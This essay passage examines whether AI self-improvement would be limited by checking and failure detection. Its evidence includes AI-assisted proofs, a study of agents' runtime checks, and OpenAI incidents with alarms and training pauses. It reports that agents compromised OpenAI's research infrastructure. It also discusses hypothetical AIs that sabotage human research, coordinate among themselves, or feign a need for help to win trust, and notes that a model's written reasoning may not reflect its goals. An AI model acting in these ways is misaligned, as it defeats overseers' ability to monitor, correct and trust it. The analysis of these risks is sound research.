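The best-known example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that implies a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found together with Claude. Alpöge chose the problem, a personal interest since student days. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work from a toy problem towards a harder setting where the same pair of ideas might work, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the process.

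The finished proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all 175,187 files and found no errors. A second, independently written checking program also accepted everything the main theorems depend on. The proof is therefore correct, even though nobody has yet read and understood all of it.

An earlier attempt had gone less well. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, but had found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the problem. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it, which Alpöge and a colleague did. The failed attempt still produced something useful, unlike most of the dead ends in the shadow evaluations.

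In July Alpöge had also used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, another problem open for decades. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the problem, and Alpöge left the model to work on it during the football World Cup final. Several independent mathematicians then verified the answer.

Theoretical computer science has similar cases. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and researchers had long assumed that no method could be substantially faster than the standard ones. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of that assumption, having simplified and strengthened a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the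 P ≠ NP conjecture. This was a famous open problem from the 1970s, so the AI did not have to think of the question.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people must supply the new ideas. According to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, and later guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Someone who still thinks that an AI will get stuck for lack of an idea needs to explain why ideas about AI development are harder to find than the ideas behind this proof. One possible reason is that Claude had Alpöge's guidance. But Alpöge was only one expert, and Claude went beyond what Alpöge had managed without Claude.

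### How far a check can reach

The proofs came from a field in which a computer can reject every false step, so an agent can try many bad ideas without any of them ending up in the answer. It has no such guarantee when only another AI, which may be wrong, checks its work.

Explaining the Riemann proof is a different sort of task because, although the route is known, no program can tell whether a reader will understand the explanation. AI systems seem to be worse at writing for people than at proving things for a computer. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it had grown to 265 pages, but it still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. That draft was only two days old, so it is weak evidence. The AI-written papers in the shadow evaluations were so hard to follow that the researchers had to ask for rewrites.

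Yudkowsky expects AI's success in mathematics to spread to AI research. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the argument that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes some ways of making AI better. Williams considers the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because there is no definite test of how well a wedding is planned.

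*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that AI systems use to improve themselves, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. Researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement with higher-ranked signals, which supports a link between progress and checking. Most of the papers were only months old, and the survey could include only what AI companies choose to publish, so it may miss the most advanced work.

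How much this limits a takeoff depends on how much of AI development needs open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to bring fast progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but not an explosion. If the open-ended work stayed at human speed, it would soon limit the overall pace, like the human steps in the 100-step project. One objection is that a large enough gain in efficiency would produce a more capable model, which might also be better at open-ended work.

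The essay also contains a modern form of the objection about unforeseen obstacles, which is that some bottlenecks may be invisible today because they aren't yet holding anything up. Few people saw how important good practice environments for training would become, or how much energy infrastructure data centres would need, until companies needed them. These examples show that unforeseen bottlenecks do occur, but they are weaker evidence that an AI couldn't deal with them, because once people recognised each need, they could largely meet it with money and known kinds of work.

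Recognising what needs checking may be harder than checking it. Chen and colleagues treat these as separate problems, and a better checker solves only the second. Claude helped to prove a conjecture that Riemann had stated 167 years earlier, but when an AI project stalls for an unknown reason, nobody has stated the problem yet. The agent must decide whether to doubt the idea, the data or the test. The TabPFN agent doubted only the idea, even though six approaches had failed and it had four days left.

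## Whether a system notices failures it did not expect

An agent has to notice that something is wrong before it can decide whether to doubt its idea, its data or its test. A crash is obvious, but a training run can also finish on time, with good scores, and produce a model that is worse at something nobody thought to test.

### Four steps

Dealing with an unexpected failure takes four steps:

1. Detection: noticing that something has gone wrong.
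2. Diagnosis: finding the cause.
3. Repair: removing the cause, or working around it.
4. Confirmation: checking that the repair worked and broke nothing else.

Skill at diagnosis, repair and confirmation can't make up for poor detection. An agent that noticed 40% of its failures and succeeded at each of those later steps 95% of the time would deal with about 34% of its failures. Perfecting the later steps would raise this only to 40%, whereas noticing 95% of failures would raise it to 81%.

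Much of the encouraging evidence about AI agents covers only what happens after someone notices a failure. An engineer had noticed the crashing training jobs at Anthropic before Claude traced the cause in two hours. Retrying a task also helps only if the agent knows that its first try failed. Apparent successes need checking for a similar reason. The gains GPT-5 seemed to make in the NanoGPT speedrun vanished when METR measured them again.

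### A fault that spread to later models

If a self-improving system changes the wrong part of itself or relies on a faulty signal of success, it can introduce hidden faults and pass them on to its successors, according to *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improving agents (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real but harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors, but no test score fell sharply. In November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

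Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI staff found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. They used Codex to compare training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs that didn't, and found that a reward meant to encourage the nerdy style tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned them. The habit had also spread to responses outside that personality. One likely route was the reuse of model outputs as training data, since OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5.

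People noticed the problem, and an AI helped diagnose it. OpenAI then removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model had the habit too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress it in Codex.

Faster development would make such delays more harmful. If a fault takes four months to find, one or two successors inherit it when a new model starts training every three months, and eight or nine inherit it when one starts every two weeks. AI could also search for faults faster, but people found this one by using the models and noticing that they seemed strange, which happens at human speed.

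### Programs that failed without an alarm

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) measured detection separately from repair. Agents wrote programs to carry out a task without calling an AI model at every step. Each agent ran its program, studied the failures, revised the code and kept the version that did the task best. This worked well. For example, programs that manage a simulated online service went from meeting their targets in 0.7 of 16 hours to about 15.

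In some of the program formats, the agent also had to write runtime checks, code that tests at every step whether the program's assumptions still hold. If events contradict an assumption at least three times, and more often than they confirm it, the program raises an alarm. In real use, the alarm would call the agent back.

Cao and colleagues then froze the programs and changed their surroundings. For example, an action might stop having its usual effect, or a service might respond differently to a request. Separate AI sessions that had not seen the programs wrote most of the changes, and the team kept only those that left the task possible. A program counted as failing if its performance fell below half its original level. A detector counted as missing the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of the test episodes.

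The team compared the checks with two simple detectors. The first raises an alarm when the program's success falls below half its usual level. The second is a general monitor that learns the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs and raises an alarm when a run leaves those ranges. The table gives the results for programs written by OpenAI's Codex, the strongest agent in the study.

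| Domain | Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the outcome rule | Missed by the general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Rescue divers in an arcade game | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | Clear the levels of an arcade game | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Service autoscaling | Add and remove capacity for a simulated service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | Compile a daily report from several apps | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% |
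| Craftax | Survive in an open-ended game | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

In four of the five domains, the checks missed half or more of the failures. Programs written by six other models missed 65% of failures in service autoscaling. Excess caution about raising alarms doesn't fully explain the misses, because in Seaquest the checks also raised alarms in 21% of episodes in which nothing had changed. The general monitor caught most failures in the first three domains. Its perfect score in Craftax is weak evidence that it can detect failures, because it also raised alarms on 68% of normal days.

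One Seaquest program shows how a correct check can miss a total failure. The program steers a submarine towards divers, and a check tests whether touching a diver adds one to the number on board. After one of the changes, the divers swam away. The submarine never touched another diver, so the check had nothing to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to none, and the program raised no alarm in ten episodes.

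Finally, the team called the agents back to the failing programs, whether or not there had been an alarm, without telling them what had changed. In a second set of Seaquest tests with 107 failures, the programs raised an alarm on 30, and Codex repaired 27 of these. It also repaired 69 of the 77 failures without an alarm. If it had been called back only after alarms, it would have repaired 25% of the failures instead of 90%. Half of these programs contained no checks because their formats didn't require any. In service autoscaling and AppWorld, Codex repaired every failure without an alarm. Two weaker models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, rarely managed to repair the autoscaling programs, so a better alarm would have helped them much less.

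### What closes the gap

When Cao and colleagues added 32 randomly chosen statistics to the checks of the Seaquest programs, the share of missed failures fell to 4%. So the records contained evidence of failure that the original checks didn't cover.

Telling Codex what the checks were for made almost as much difference. The team added one paragraph to the instructions, explaining that nobody would watch the program and that the agent could be called back only if an assumption broke. New Seaquest programs then missed 6% of failures, down from 69% under the standard instructions. In AppWorld, the miss rate fell from 95% to 0%. The team had wrongly predicted that most of the gap would remain. But the same paragraph did little for three open models, which still missed 84% to 100% of failures in AppWorld.

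All 16 of the new Seaquest programs checked their own progress, for example by setting a deadline for the next delivery of divers. Without these checks, they would have missed 70% of failures. Codex didn't get better at checking its assumptions about how the game works. An AppWorld program can't find out whether its report is correct, so Codex compared independent ways of getting the same information. Asking for broad coverage was much less successful. When Codex was asked to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of normal episodes.

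The system may therefore be missing an alarm, which doesn't have to be human. A one-line rule outperformed the checks in three domains. This weakens the rescue version of the objection, because simple code can often do the job of an engineer who only notices that something has stopped working. But people wrote the paragraph that led Codex to build better alarms, and an AI in charge of its own development would have to realise on its own that nobody else was watching. Nothing in the study's improvement process rewarded good detection. A process that did might close the gap without any such paragraph, but nobody has tested this yet.

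Better failure detection greatly improved results when Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day runs of failing Seaquest programs in which the change came before the fourth day. Without any repair, the programs achieved 35% of their normal success over the ten days. They achieved 46% when their own checks triggered repairs, 81% with the general monitor, and 86% with an alarm on the day of the change. Even a perfect repairer would have raised the 46% only to 47% if it depended on the programs' own checks.

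The general monitor often raises false alarms, which would matter in AI research because almost everything there changes constantly. It raised alarms in 52% to 69% of the cases in which the first three kinds of program still worked after a change. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 harmless changes and ten harmful ones, and its monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones but also raises alarms for 60% of the harmless ones. Only about one alarm in 64 is then real. Every alarm has to be investigated, which an AI can do if investigations take few resources. In service autoscaling, the general monitor remained better than the programs' own checks until each repair session cost as much as 3.7 days of normal work.

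The outcome rule raises far fewer needless alarms, but it requires a measure of success. A laboratory has such a measure when a failure halves a benchmark score. No score revealed the goblins, which makes them more like the AppWorld reports. A monitor that compared GPT-5.1's vocabulary with its predecessor's would have found them, but probably among thousands of harmless differences.

The programs were small, and there were few outside Seaquest. Five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures in the first set of Seaquest tests, which included programs without checks. The 95% interval for the share of failures missed in Kangaroo runs from 13% to 91%. The exact percentages may not carry over to AI development, but the study is strong evidence that an agent can be good at repairing failures but bad at setting up ways to detect them.

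### When the AI's own behaviour is the problem

An agent has a reason to repair a program that no longer does its task, but it may have no reason to correct an unexpected problem in its own behavior.

On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the containers (closed-off environments for running software) in which it trains models. It later restored them with many more restrictions. Some of the training that continued during the two-week pause tested the new safeguards.

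OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case from that month, in which a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited use inside the company. Tests had also missed some of these failures, and ordinary use revealed them, much as it did with the goblins. Staff paused access to the model, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

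Since then the company has automated more of the detection. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes rules that require monitoring tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that in a later incident in September, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers then stepped in.

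So an alarm can be automatic even when the problem is the AI's behaviour. People still have to decide that the behaviour is unacceptable and stop it, at least until the AI can be trusted to do so. A second AI could take over some of this work, but one from the same training might have the same fault. Fortune also points out that the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always accurately reflect its goals, which limits what any monitor can learn from it.

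OpenAI's agents were not stuck, so they did not need these interventions to keep working. If nobody had noticed the agents' behaviour, it might have done a lot of damage without slowing AI progress at all.

### Whether an AI could trust its successor

Like OpenAI, an AI that builds a more capable successor may find that the successor has goals its builder didn't intend. Researchers use "alignment" to mean giving an AI the goals its builder intended. Salib, a law professor, first argued in May 2023 that this problem would make AIs reluctant to improve themselves.

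Training rewards behaviour rather than installing goals directly. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests, which required keys, in a setting that always had more chests than keys. They then put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests. Because it had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, even though half were useless.

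Salib applies this to an AI whose training rewards it for making paper clips, and which learns to value bending metal. If it trains a successor with exactly the same reward, the successor may discover that casting paper clips is more efficient and learn to value casting instead. The successor would do better by the reward but be a disaster for the first AI's goals, because it would be a more capable rival that would use the metal for something else. The first AI can't simply copy its real goals into the successor, since they are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

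The outcome depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising this danger, and aligning a successor. Salib thinks that recognising the danger is the easiest, because most people can understand it. Few people can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If AIs learn to recognise the danger first and to align a successor last, an AI of roughly human ability will be able to improve itself but will decline to until it has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts a plateau at about the human level, "at least if AIs have their way". The economist Joshua Gans had made a similar case with formal models, but he assumed that an AI could never solve alignment, whereas Salib needs to assume only that it is hard.

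Critics have three main replies. The first is that AIs may find alignment easier than people do, because the minds produced by two AI training processes will probably resemble each other more than either resembles a human mind. A reader makes this argument in the comments on *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem*, a forum post about this question. It is plausible, but in the paper clip example, a small difference between the goals of two AIs with the same reward was enough to make them rivals.

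Another reply is that an AI can improve by safer means. It could keep learning, obtain more hardware or run more copies of itself, and put off building a new kind of successor. AIDE², for example, improved its scaffold without changing the models inside it. Salib accepts that better hardware carries relatively little risk of changing an AI's goals, but expects people to notice an AI that tries to build a chip factory. Copies are risky because even an exact copy can conflict with the original. If an AI's goal is that it should itself bend as much metal as possible, its copy would compete with it for metal. The safer methods would probably also be slower, as another commenter on the forum post says, so under this reply the takeoff stays autonomous but loses some speed.

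Finally, an AI might not care whether its goals change. People differ a lot in how much they mind such changes, and AIs may too. Self-improvement would continue if even one AI were willing. If 20 AIs could improve themselves and each had a 90% chance of declining, all 20 would decline only 12% of the time, assuming they decided independently. Salib answers that the first such AIs would be few and could coordinate better than people, perhaps by showing one another their code. They might even sabotage human research to prevent anyone from building a more capable AI. That may be possible, but it would be very hard for AIs that are only about as capable as people.

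*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, takes the more traditional view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. It adds that they may not change in ways people would like. Salib agrees that greater ability is useful, but doubts that an AI would benefit if that ability belonged to a successor with different goals.

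Agents already do much of the work on their successors, but this hardly tests Salib's prediction, because researchers assign the work and companies decide whether to train the next model. A company that wanted to continue could also try to train away any reluctance in its agents.

If an AI did stop for the reason Salib gives, it might ask people for help. The forum post describes a hypothetical AI of roughly human ability that offers researchers a share of what it wants from the future in return for help keeping its goals stable. The post calls this "a really really bad plan". The AI might only pretend to need help to win the researchers' trust, and it would probably solve its own version of the problem before they solved theirs. The researchers might also have little to offer, since they don't know how to align a more capable AI either.
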